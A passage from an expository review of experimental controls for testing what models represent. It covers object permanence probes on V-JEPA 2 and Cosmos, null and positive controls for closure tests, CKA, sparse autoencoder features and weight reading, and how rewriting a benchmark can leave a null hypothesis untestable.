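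Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, tested a different rival explanation, that V-JEPA reacts to unusual patterns of motion. Flipping a video left to right, turning it upside down or playing it backwards preserves the relevant motion statistics, but only the left-right flip always leaves the physics plausible. On GRASP, one of the benchmarks that Garrido and colleagues used, V-JEPA's measured surprise rose for the upside-down and backward videos but not for the left-right flips, as the concept claim predicts. On IntPhys it rose only for the left-right flips. This contradicts the concept claim, but unusual motion doesn't explain it either, since all three changes preserve the motion statistics.

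### Two worlds that differ only where the ball is hidden

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, looked at what the predictor produces for the hidden region itself. They tested V-JEPA 2, a later version, in three sizes called ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g, from smallest to largest. In their computer-drawn scenes, a ball moves along a row in front of a textured background. Each test has four steps:

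1. Remove the strip that contains the ball's path from the encoder's input, starting at a chosen moment.
2. Let the predictor fill in the activations for the missing strip.
3. Run the encoder on two complete versions of the video. The ball continues along the strip in one and vanishes in the other, and every pixel outside the strip is the same in both.
4. Check which version's activations are closer to the prediction.

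The researchers repeat the comparison for each pair of frames, or every 0.27 seconds, in 60 scenes. The two-way decision is the share of scenes in which the prediction is closer to the version with the ball. A decision of 0.92 means the prediction was closer to that version in 55 of the 60 scenes, not that the model was 92 per cent confident.

The decision treats a near tie and a clear win alike, so Xie and Alanwar also calculate a signed distance,

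e = (distance to "absent" − distance to "present") / distance between the two versions

If the prediction is 10 units from the version without the ball and 9 from the version with it, and the versions are 5 units apart, then e = (10 − 9)/5 = 0.2. The value is positive when the prediction is closer to the version with the ball and negative when it is closer to the version without it.

A model with no memory would probably fill the strip with background, which resembles the version without the ball, and so score close to 0 rather than the 0.5 expected from guessing between two options. The researchers therefore needed other comparisons to find out what each rival explanation predicts.

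### What each comparison represents

The table shows the two-way decision for ViT-H, by time since the ball was last visible.

| Condition | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| No ball ever drawn | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ball left the frame | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Copy of the last view | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
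| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| No ball ever drawn | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Copy of the last view | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

If the researchers never draw a ball, any "present" decision must come from a bias in the predictor or the measurement. At 0 seconds, the decision is still "present" in 67 per cent of these scenes, which makes a stationary ball's perfect score at that time less impressive. The bias soon fades, but a moving ball's score also falls, from 0.92 to 0.00 within 0.27 seconds.

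Copying the last view amounts to predicting that nothing has changed. This works very well for a stationary ball, so even a perfect score there couldn't show that a model represents hidden objects in any richer way. From 0.53 seconds on, ViT-H keeps the stationary ball in only 41 per cent of scenes on average, while copying keeps it in 97 to 98 per cent. The high score for copying also shows that the measurement can detect a ball when the activations contain one.

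In the third comparison, a ball on the same row leaves the frame just as the strip disappears from the input. This control represents a model that registers that the scene recently contained a ball, but not where the ball is now. For ViT-H, it gives the same decisions as never drawing a ball.

When the ball is visible, a linear probe on the encoder's activations detects it every time, even with a radius of only four pixels, so poor detection of visible objects doesn't explain the failure. The encoder also represents some things that are out of sight. When an opaque box closes over the ball and moves on, a probe on the activations for the box identifies whether the ball is inside with 91 to 100 per cent accuracy for 3.5 seconds. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames that show the ball, so this is not evidence of a memory that lasts from one clip to the next.

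Xie and Alanwar opened the box after 0.53 seconds and applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output for the inside of the box. The probe found the ball in 2 per cent of scenes, and in none after longer delays. Yet a new probe, trained on the predictor's output, could tell these scenes from either control with at least 99 per cent accuracy. The output therefore still depends on what happened to the ball, but not in the form the encoder uses for a visible ball.

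The signed distance e also shows that some trace of the ball survives. As the decision for the moving ball falls from 0.92 to 0.00, e falls only from +0.014 to −0.030, which is still above the −0.094 measured when no ball was ever drawn. On another scale, where 0 is the version without the ball and 1 is the version with it, ViT-H's prediction after 0.53 seconds is at 0.43, compared with 0.14 when no ball was drawn and 0.87 for the copy. A ball that left the frame gives 0.15 to 0.19, so the trace depends on where the ball went. The ball's presence is still decodable, but the claim that the predictor represents it as it would a visible ball fails.

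### The ball in the moving box

Xie and Alanwar also tested Cosmos-Predict1-4B, a model from Nvidia that divides a video into chunks of about one second and predicts the tokens of the next chunk from those before it. A box closes over a ball, stays put or moves along the row, and then opens. The researchers calculate

evidence = log P(tokens with the ball) − log P(tokens without the ball)

for the area of the box when it opens. This is the logarithm of a ratio between two probabilities that the model gives, in units called nats, and each extra nat multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. The tokens for a ball are harder to predict than those for an empty box, so the raw evidence is biased against the ball. To correct for this, the researchers subtract the evidence from a control and call the difference memory.

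| Box | Time hidden | Memory, compared with a box that never held a ball | Memory, compared with a ball that left the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 |
| Moving | 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 |
| Stationary | 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 |
| Stationary | 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 |

With only the first control, Cosmos appears to remember the ball in the moving box. After 1.07 seconds, its measured memory is +20.1 nats, and it is positive in 27 of the 30 scenes. The comparison refutes the null hypothesis that seeing the ball has no effect on Cosmos's predictions.

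This result doesn't establish that Cosmos connects the ball with the box, because any video that shows a ball may make the model more likely to predict one somewhere. The exit control tests this possibility by showing the same ball on the same row, but having it leave the frame as the box closes. The box that never held a ball can't test it, because no ball appears in that condition. For the moving box, the memory is −2.7 nats compared with the exit control (95 per cent interval −9.0 to 3.0) and 20.1 nats compared with the box that never held a ball. A ball leaving the frame therefore raises the evidence for a ball in the box by 20.1 − (−2.7) = 22.8 nats, slightly more than a ball that goes into the box does.

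Adding the exit control therefore reversed the conclusion about the moving box. The conclusion about the stationary box still holds, but the apparent memory is smaller, because 15.1 of the 35.8 nats after 1.07 seconds also arise when the ball has left the frame. The remaining 20.7 nats are good evidence that Cosmos links the ball to a place, and they show that a model's result can exceed the exit control.

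The result of −10.3 nats is harder to interpret. A model whose predictions didn't depend on what was in the box should score about zero against the exit control, but the interval here runs from −17.4 to −3.6. The two conditions probably differ in some other way that affects the predictions. Xie and Alanwar have no explanation for the negative sign and don't interpret it. The result doesn't support the claim that Cosmos remembers the ball, but the exit control may not be a perfectly neutral comparison.

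The researchers abandoned a first version of this test because it also scored chunks that came after the video had shown the ball again. Cosmos predicts each chunk of a video from all the earlier ones. Once the box has opened and shown the ball, even a model with no memory could predict that the ball will still be there a second later. A high score would therefore have been likely with or without object permanence, so the likelihood ratio would have been close to 1, as in the cup films where the ball stays in view. The effect of seeing the ball could easily have been much larger than any effect of object permanence, since the evidence is 153.4 nats higher when the ball stays visible than when the box never held one. The final version scores only the first chunk in which the two videos differ. A language model had helped to write the faulty code, and the researchers disclose the error in their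 statement on the use of AI tools.

### Why a better IntPhys score doesn't identify the concept

Xie and Alanwar next trained V-JEPA 2's predictor for 3,000 steps on computer-drawn scenes, many of which showed balls entering boxes that later opened. ViT-H then predicted the ball in the reopened box in every test scene where it had entered the box, and in none where it had left the frame or never appeared. Its IntPhys score rose from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent. Taken alone, these results might suggest that learning about containers improved the model's grasp of object permanence, and that IntPhys measured the improvement.

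To test this explanation, the researchers trained other copies on similar scenes without the container exercise. In one set of scenes objects moved normally, in another nothing moved, and in a third every object jumped to a random place in each frame.

| Training of ViT-H | IntPhys, two-frame rule | IntPhys, minimum rule | Hidden moving ball after 1.07 s | Ball in a closed box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
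| None added | 84.2% | 70.0% | 0.03 | at most 0.17 |
| With containers | 93.3% | 91.4% | – | 1.00 |
| Objects move normally | 94.3% | 93.3% | 0.88 | at most 0.30 |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 0.18 | at most 0.30 |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 91.0% | 0.58 | at most 0.30 |

The two-frame rule predicts 14 frames from two, and the minimum rule takes the lowest surprise across several input lengths. The last three rows average the IntPhys scores of three training runs.

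The copies trained on scenes where objects moved normally or not at all improved as much on IntPhys as the one trained with containers, although they rarely predicted a ball in a closed box. IntPhys is about objects behind screens, not containers, so this mismatch may not be a fair criticism of it. But its scores don't follow performance on a hidden moving ball either. Under the two-frame rule, training with motion and training without it give almost the same IntPhys score, while the decisions for a hidden moving ball are 0.88 with motion and 0.18 without.

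Even training on scenes in which objects never stay in one place raised the score by 4.5 points. The model can't have learned from those scenes that objects persist, so part of the improvement probably comes from practice with computer-drawn images. The rest depends on the scoring rule. With two frames, training on scenes where nothing moves helps more than training on scenes where objects jump, but the difference disappears under the minimum rule. Several changes in the model could therefore raise the IntPhys score, and a researcher can't tell from the score alone which one occurred.

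This conclusion applies to these networks and to the researchers' version of the benchmark. Under their minimum rule, the original ViT-H scores 70.0 per cent, while others have reported 87 to 98 per cent for V-JEPA models, so the researchers may not have reproduced the published procedure. The training also did not help on the harder *IntPhys 2*, where ViT-H scored 52.8 to 54.0 per cent before it and 51.2 to 54.2 per cent after. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that models often perform at chance on that benchmark and that people perform almost perfectly.

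Xie and Alanwar's test has a similar weakness. The copy trained on randomly jumping objects keeps a hidden stationary ball in 88 to 100 per cent of scenes, as often as the copies trained on objects that persist. A high score for a stationary ball after training on this kind of scene could therefore reflect familiarity with the images or a tendency to copy. The perfect container score is also unsurprising, since the same program drew the training and test scenes. The container score fell to between 0.85 and 0.97 when the backgrounds came from natural videos.

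### Changing the question changes the answer

A supporter of V-JEPA 2 could object that the main test differs from what the predictor was trained to do. The original training hid the same region, about 90 per cent of the picture, in every frame. In the main test, the strip disappears halfway through and everything around it stays visible, so the predictor can fill the gap with nearby background.

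Xie and Alanwar tested this objection by recreating the training conditions. ViT-H then kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, with decisions between 0.87 and 1.00, while the control without a ball fell to 0.02 after the first step. ViT-L and ViT-g still lost the ball within 0.27 seconds. The objection is therefore right about ViT-H, which loses a moving ball almost at once only when most of the picture is visible, but not about the other two models. Even so, ViT-H may not be following the ball's movement, because in the main test a copy of the last view also keeps a moving ball for about a second in most scenes.

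The study is also limited because all the decisions about balls come from one drawing program, with one speed and one row of movement. The researchers did not run the two-world test on real videos of hidden objects or on a model with a built-in memory. They say such a model would be their first addition. With 60 scenes, a decision near 0.5 is uncertain by about 0.13 in either direction, so small differences between conditions mean little, but the fall from 0.92 to 0.00 is far larger than this uncertainty.

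### Processes that continue out of sight

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) uses more realistic scenes to test models that generate video from a picture and instructions. In one of its 225 tasks, a match burns while a card hides it or the camera turns away. When the match comes back into view, it should have burned further. A model that copies the last view must fail this task, though it would do almost perfectly with a stationary ball.

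None of the nine models they scored succeeded in more than 8.7 per cent of tasks. Many kept the scene frozen while it was out of sight. A model might fail because it can't generate burning matches at all, so the researchers also ran the tasks without hiding anything. For the two best models, Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, the process continued in 84.6 per cent of fully visible videos and 17.4 per cent of interrupted ones. The second figure is a little higher than the average of the two models' main results, about 15 per cent, but that difference is small compared with the gap between visible and interrupted videos.

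In the interrupted videos, however, the match is out of sight and the model also has to follow an extra instruction, such as bringing in a card and taking it away again. The researchers excluded videos in which the model failed to hide the scene, but generating the card could still interfere with generating the flame. A video in which the card moves past beside the match, without covering it, would separate the two effects. If the match then burned normally, the extra instruction could not be the cause.

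Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes containers that move. In one task, two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and open again. A model that copies the earlier picture fails, because each object should now be on the other side. People compare pairs of generated videos without knowing which model made them, and their preferences produce a ranking. This ranking does not measure how often a model puts the right object in the right box, so it does not provide a score that a model without object permanence should be unable to exceed. The Cosmos result suggests adding a version of such tasks in which the object visibly leaves the scene before its box closes. If a model still draws the object when the box opens, its successes in the ordinary version are not evidence that it kept track of what was inside.

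## Checking a test on cases with known answers

Xie and Alanwar scored a copy of the last view, which showed that their measurement can detect a ball if the activations contain one. Researchers can check any test this way before trusting its result on a new candidate. They run it on null cases, which are known to lack the property, and on positive controls, which are known to have it.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) turns this idea into three rates:

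- The null acceptance rate is the share of null cases that the test accepts.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of genuine cases that the test accepts.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out null cases, that a second, independent test also supports.

A test can get a perfect null acceptance rate of 0 by rejecting everything, or a perfect positive acceptance rate of 1 by accepting everything, so neither rate alone shows whether the test works. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the positive rate divided by the null rate. The consequence agreement rate covers candidates that are not empty but may not be what the researcher claims. For example, part of a network may respond to the word "dog" without affecting anything the network predicts about dogs.

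### The constant reduction

You can predict how a cup of coffee cools in a room largely from its current temperature, without knowing the position of every molecule. Physicists say that such a simplified description has closure, meaning that the current values of its variables are enough to predict their future values. They commonly take closure as evidence that a description has captured what matters.

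The constant reduction, Q(x) = 0, where x is the full state, replaces the temperature with the number 0 whatever the coffee is doing. It has perfect closure, because the prediction that the number will still be 0 in a minute is always right, but it contains no information about the coffee. Further observations can't expose this problem because the prediction never fails.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports that the constant reduction passed a closure test on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems. The other five failed numerically because the program had to translate the constant back into a full state, and the equations of those systems are undefined at the state it used. A version without this step passes on all 129.

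To reject the constant reduction, the researchers added a second requirement. They chose in advance some observables, quantities that a useful description should retain, and calculated

preservation = 1 − (error in the observables after reduction) / (variation in the observables)

A description that keeps everything scores 1, and one that gives the same answer for every state can't score above 0. The best single answer is the average, and its error equals the variation. Passing required a score above 0.5, so the constant description failed on every one of the 129 systems.

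They also built systems in which some combinations of variables change slowly and others quickly die away. A genuine reduction keeps the slow ones. On one such system, three null cases gave these results:

| Null case | Closure error (must be below 0.25) | Preservation (must be above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.000 | −0.54 |
| Only the fast combinations | 0.000 | −0.50 |
| Random combinations | 2.167 | 0.18 |

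The fast combinations soon settle at zero, so they are easy to predict for much the same reason as the constant. Across 24 systems of this kind, closure alone accepted 47 of 72 null cases and all 24 genuine reductions. A genuine reduction was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to pass as one of these null cases. With both requirements, the test accepted all 24 genuine reductions and none of the null cases.

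If the 72 cases were independent, this result would make it unlikely that the test accepts much more than 4 per cent of nulls. But they are 24 versions of each of three constructions, so the figure may not apply to other kinds of empty description. The perfect positive rate was also measured by giving the test the exact right answer. When a program had to estimate the reduction from each system, the test accepted only 17 of 24, and tilting a true reduction by about two to five degrees was enough to make the test reject it. On the 129 chaotic systems, the test accepted none of the researchers' own candidates. The researchers attribute this to their method for proposing reductions, which can't represent curved ones, but the test still hasn't been shown to accept a correct reduction on those systems.

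The same weakness can affect attempts to build world models. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* discusses a proposed objective that rewards simple descriptions and accurate predictions. If the predictions are about the description's own variables rather than observations, the constant reduction beats every real description.

### A similarity score that never uses the mapping

Researchers often compare two networks with centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. For each network, they make a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. CKA measures how well the two tables agree, from 0 to 1. Its most common version, which Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, write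 as a distance, corresponds to the similarity

CKA = ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ × ‖BBᵀ‖)

A and B are tables of the two networks' activations for the same inputs, with averages subtracted. The double bars denote a table's overall size, and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns.

Suppose a researcher claims that a mapping W translates the first network's activations into the second's. W doesn't appear in the formula for CKA, so the score is the same whether W is right or wrong. Applying W before computing CKA would not solve the problem. According to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), CKA does not change if one set of activations is rotated. A rotation moves the points but preserves the distances and angles between them, so a correct mapping and a rotated version of it would still score the same.

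*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested mappings between language models from the Pythia family in four configurations. A mapping passed if either CKA or R² was above 0.5. R² is the share of the variation in the second network's activations that the mapping predicts, and it is negative if the mapping does worse than always guessing the average. The scores below are medians.

| Mapping | R² | CKA | Configurations passed | Intervention score |
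|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted normally | 0.82 | 0.61 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| Pairings of inputs shuffled | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 |
| Randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | −0.01 |
| To random data with matching statistics | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 |
| Fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.01 |
| To an untrained network | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |

For the intervention score, the researchers made a small change to the first network's activations at one position in a text. They sent the change through the mapping, added the result to the second network's activations, and measured the correlation between the resulting shifts in the two networks' predictions. A mapping passed if this correlation was above 0.2. In all four configurations, only the normally fitted mapping passed.

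More data can correct chance fits, but it can't make CKA distinguish the right mapping from the wrong one. When the researchers scored R² on the same examples they had used to fit the mappings, the test accepted 80 per cent of the null cases with eight examples and 20 per cent with 8,192. CKA also becomes more precise with more examples, but it converges on the same value for both mappings. Its likelihood ratio for choosing between them is therefore 1, as in the films where the ball stays in view.

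The descriptive test accepted 12 of the 20 null cases, largely because a high score on either R² or CKA was enough to pass. Using R² alone, it would have accepted two. In a second experiment, with networks trained on protein sequences, the test using R² alone would have rejected all 15 null cases. But it would also have rejected the normally fitted mapping in at least two of the three configurations, because that mapping's median R² was only 0.47.

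No independent evidence shows that the normally fitted Pythia mapping is genuine, so this is also an assumption. The protein experiment included two better positive controls. One mapped a layer to itself, which could fail only if the code was faulty, and the other mapped a layer to the next layer of the same network. Both passed every time.

Earlier work tested similarity scores on cases with roughly known answers. Ding and colleagues gradually deleted information from the last layer of BERT, starting with the directions along which its activations varied least. CKA showed a larger change than the ordinary difference between two training runs only after they had deleted 97 per cent of the directions. By then a probe's accuracy at judging sentiment had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Another score, PWCCA, showed such a change after 55 per cent, but it exaggerated unimportant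 differences. When two networks differed only in their random starting point, PWCCA scored their seventh layers as further apart than the seventh layer is from any other layer of its own network. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that researchers have also altered activations to produce chosen CKA values while hardly affecting what the networks do.

CKA can still serve its original purpose. Kornblith and colleagues report that it reliably identifies corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting points. That claim is about whole layers and doesn't depend on a particular mapping.

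### Features that pass but may not do what their label suggests

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of "features", each of which is a direction in the activations. It has a long list of features but uses only a few for any one input. The method assumes that the other network represents more properties than it has activations by giving each property a direction. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

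*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* trained autoencoders on two layers of each of two Pythia models. It labelled each feature with the next token whose frequency rose by the largest factor when the feature was active. The test accepted a feature if this factor, the enrichment, was above 4.

The null cases were a random direction, a scrambled feature, a noisy copy of a feature and a feature that was hardly ever active. The test rejected all 16, four in each configuration. But none scored above 1.2, while the features used to make the noisy copies scored between 137 and 187. The null cases were therefore easy to reject, and rejecting them is weak evidence that the test would reject a more convincing empty feature.

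The researchers then took the 150 most enriched features in each configuration and checked whether they affected predictions of the tokens in their labels. They ablated each feature, meaning that they subtracted its contribution from the activations, and calculated

S = (extra error on the labelled token − extra error elsewhere) / standard error of the difference

They counted a feature as supported if S was above 1.96 and predictions of the labelled token got worse. For comparison, they ablated matched controls and measured the effect on the original feature's token. The controls were other features in the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly but had different labels.

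Of the 600 features, 191 had labels that were too rare in the test texts. For 118 of these, the label was the "send" in "Townsend", which came from a single article. Another four features had no suitable control. Ablation supported the labels of 45 per cent of the remaining 405 features (95 per cent interval: 29 to 58 per cent), compared with 0.5 per cent of the matched controls.

The control figure is low partly because the researchers applied a majority rule to three controls per feature. With one control per feature, the figure is 0.02, close to the 0.025 expected by chance if the controls had no specific effect. The gap is still more than 40 points, so enrichment carries information about a feature's effects.

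### What a failed positive control leaves unknown

In the ablation test, 55% of the features did not show the effects their labels suggest, but the test may have missed real effects. To find out how often it does, the researchers tried it on directions known to affect the network's output for a chosen token. They calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations most increases that output, then ablated it, which should harm predictions of that token more than other predictions.

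| Model and layer | Features supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the positive controls overall and supported 40% of the features. If it detects real features at the same rate, about 44% of the features (0.40/0.90) have the proposed effect, so most of the failures in these two configurations are probably not due to an insensitive test. The true share could be higher, because the researchers chose positive controls with strong effects and the test may miss weaker ones.

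In layer 8 of the larger model, ablating the positive controls harmed the prediction of the chosen token less than other predictions in 93 per cent of cases. The test supported 42 per cent of the ordinary features in this layer, so it can evidently detect some effects there. The controls therefore failed to produce the effect they were supposed to have, and the number of real effects the test missed is unknown. Layer 16 has the same problem, though less severely. In both layers, an unsupported feature may lack the effect, or the test may have missed it.

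A feature can also have an effect that ablation doesn't reveal. When the researchers added features where they were normally inactive, 100 of the 222 unsupported features improved predictions of their labelled token. Counting either result as support reduces the unsupported share from 0.55 to 0.30. But this second experiment had no matched controls, so it is unclear how many unrelated features would also have passed.

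Artificial data provide genuine cases without this difficulty. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The fourth, which the Pythia experiment also used, recovered 43 per cent. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

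Korznikov and colleagues also created harder null cases by training autoencoders on a real language model with some parts fixed at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on a measure of how interpretable their features were, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, likewise found similar interpretability scores when the language model itself was untrained. The partly random autoencoders still learned something, though, because their other parts were trained, and in one version the supposedly frozen directions could turn by up to 37 degrees.

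### Controls for reading a network's weights

Rikiya Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could often identify what a small network had learned to do from its weights, printed as text. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on mostly new networks. To test whether Claude was naming a familiar task whatever the weights contained, Kundu included ten untrained networks and allowed "untrained" as an answer, and Claude identified all ten.

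This refutes the simplest form of the explanation, but Claude might still recognise that a network has been trained and then guess the task from something superficial. In one experiment, Kundu padded networks for four different control tasks to eight inputs and four outputs, which was mistakenly the normal shape for one of the tasks, LunarLander. Claude answered "LunarLander" in all seven attempts on the LunarLander network, but also in 19 of 21 attempts on the other three. As a test for LunarLander networks, this answer has a positive acceptance rate of 1 and a null acceptance rate of 0.90. Using the three untrained networks in that version as the null cases instead would have given a null acceptance rate of 0.

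Another control changed the order of the units in a network's hidden layers without changing what the network computes. A sound reading of the network should not depend on that order, and Claude's success at naming Atari games was similar, at 14 of 20 before the change and 6 of 8 after. Kundu nonetheless calls the control "close to trivial". Reordering hidden units leaves each input with the same set of weights, and Claude examined the weights input by input. The reordering would therefore not affect how Claude largely recognised Pong and Breakout, which was by matching the inputs with the largest weights to memory addresses it recalled from published descriptions of the games. Kundu suggests rearranging the inputs and telling Claude about it, or training the same network again from a different starting point.

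A more informative control concerned Claude's attempts to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeated itself until it ran out of space. After Claude edited the model's weights, the model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 6.7 to as much as 58.1 per cent. Part of the edit was equivalent to choosing each token more randomly and penalising tokens already used more strongly. Kundu applied that part alone, which could have reproduced all of the improvement or none of it. It produced 14.2 of the 51.4 points gained in mathematics, but 30.0 of the 32.1 points gained on an instruction-following benchmark. The rest of the edit therefore mattered for mathematics but had no measurable effect on following instructions.

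Kundu also had Claude edit Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself. Gemma's mathematics score changed by −0.8 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 0.2. This fits the explanation that the Qwen edits removed an obstacle rather than adding mathematical ability, but it is a single run on a different, smaller model.

### Who chooses the null cases?

The most serious objection to these methods is that a researcher can get almost any null acceptance rate by choosing the null cases. Someone who wants a test to look good can choose easy cases, and a critic can add harder ones until the test fails. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports that its first three null cases for the mapping test gave a rate of 0. The researchers judged those cases too weak and added others, and the published rate is 0.60.

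Their proposal is to list null cases by what each type preserves and what it destroys:

| Type | Preserves | Destroys | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerate | Nothing | All structure | The constant reduction |
| Randomised | The number of dimensions | Any relation to the source | A random direction |
| Correspondence-breaking | The statistics of each side | The pairing between them | A rotated mapping |
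| Structure-preserving | The invariance itself | Only its status as redundant | A real symmetry that looks like a superfluous variable |
| Task-confounded | A trained model's geometry | The meaning of the input | A mapping fitted on disjoint text |
| Below threshold | Statistical significance | A size larger than the noise | A small calibration error |

Reporting the types separately prevents easy cases from hiding a failure. If the researchers had added 16 more untrained networks to the mapping test and it had rejected them all, the overall pass rate would have fallen from 12 in 20 to 12 in 36. The pass rate for rotated mappings would still have been three in four.

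The paper also measures how evenly a list covers its types, using the exponential of the entropy:

effective number of types = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of null cases of type i. The mapping test had two correspondence-breaking cases and one each of three other types, so the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the result is 3.79 out of a possible 4. But this measures variety, not difficulty. The null features for the autoencoder test score 2.83 out of 3, although every one of them was far below the threshold.

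The choice of null cases matters more for showing that a test is adequate than for showing that it is inadequate. If a test accepts even one null case, passing it doesn't establish the claim. CKA fails whichever rotation the researchers choose, because its formula ignores all rotations. But no list of rejected cases can prove a test adequate, since the test may still accept the next case. If the list is sorted by type, critics can at least see which cases are missing, including claims weakened until they are trivially true, a type that the paper recommends but did not test.

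Xie and Alanwar's exit control filled such a gap in the Cosmos experiment because it keeps the ball visible and removes only its link to the box.

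## How rewriting a test can make the null hypothesis untestable

Most tests need revision. Xie and Alanwar replaced one version of their Cosmos test because it scored parts of the video in which the ball had already reappeared, and the new version was better. But a revision can also ruin a sound test, even when the researcher has a good reason for it. Sometimes the revised null hypothesis predicts the same score as the concept claim, so no result can distinguish them. In other cases it predicts a score so low that even a model with no understanding would score higher, and the null hypothesis would be rejected anyway.

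### Dropping ambiguous items

Suppose the test of whether a language model understands who chases whom has 100 sentences. In 60 of them, such as "The dog chased the cat", the chaser comes first. In the other 40, such as "It was the cat that the dog chased", the chaser comes second. A model that always picks the first animal scores 60 per cent, and one that understands the sentences scores 100 per cent.

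A few volunteers then misread sentences of the second kind, and the researcher drops all 40 as ambiguous. Ambiguity is a reasonable concern, because an item with no clear right answer penalises models that understand it. But on the remaining 60 sentences, the rule and the concept always give the same answer, so a model that follows the rule now scores 100 per cent too. A perfect score therefore no longer refutes the rule, because it fits both hypotheses equally well.

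Dropping only some of the 40 sentences does less harm, but the overall score is misleading. With 10 of them left, the rule scores 60 out of 70, or 86 per cent, which could be mistaken for understanding with a few errors. The rule still scores zero on those 10 sentences, so the researcher should report that score separately.

The researcher can detect the damage by counting the dropped items on which the hypotheses disagree. If ambiguity had nothing to do with the rule, these should make up about 40 per cent of the dropped items. Suppose the researcher drops 10 sentences and all 10 have the chaser second. That would happen by chance about once in 20,000 times. It would show that the test has lost some of its power to refute the rule, though it wouldn't prove bias, since unusual word order is harder to read. Replacing the awkward sentences with ones like "The cat was chased by the dog" would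 solve the problem, because that sentence is clear and the rule still gives the wrong answer.

*CP-Agent* (2025) clarified 31 ambiguous problems, rather than removing them, in a benchmark of constraint problems such as planning the shortest tour of a set of cities. For instance, it stated whether to round or truncate distances.

Researchers often find faulty test questions by looking for those that models get wrong. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a method that flags questions on which unusually many models fail, then uses a language model to help decide which ones people should review. Across nine benchmarks, 84 per cent of the flagged questions had demonstrable flaws. But if most models followed the first-animal rule, the method would flag exactly the 40 sentences that expose it. Reviewers could guard against this by judging a mix of flagged and unflagged questions without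 knowing which were flagged.

### Keeping only what a baseline gets wrong

The opposite rewrite removes items that are too easy. If the first-animal rule gets 60 sentences right, those sentences don't help to refute it, so the researcher keeps only the other 40. The rule scores zero on these by construction, so a coin flip, which gets half of them right, beats it by 50 points.

A score of 50 per cent refutes the hypothesis that the model always picks the first animal, but it is not evidence that the model understands the sentences, because a model that always picks the second animal would score 100 per cent. The table gives the score each strategy would get on four versions of the test.

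| Version | First animal | Second animal | Coin flip | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 sentences | 60% | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| The 40 dropped | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Only the 40 kept | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| The 40 and 40 of the others | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Only the last version holds both rules to the level of guessing, and it costs 20 sentences.

Researchers call the automated form of this rewrite adversarial filtering. *SWAG* (2018), a multiple-choice test of common sense, used an early form that repeatedly trained a model to recognise wrong answers and replaced those it recognised with ones that fooled it. A later method, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, using activations from a larger model, and discards whole items that most of the classifiers predict correctly. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) presents AFLite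 as a way to remove biases that let models succeed for the wrong reasons. After AFLite filtered the image collection ImageNet, the strongest model's accuracy fell by nearly 21 percentage points.

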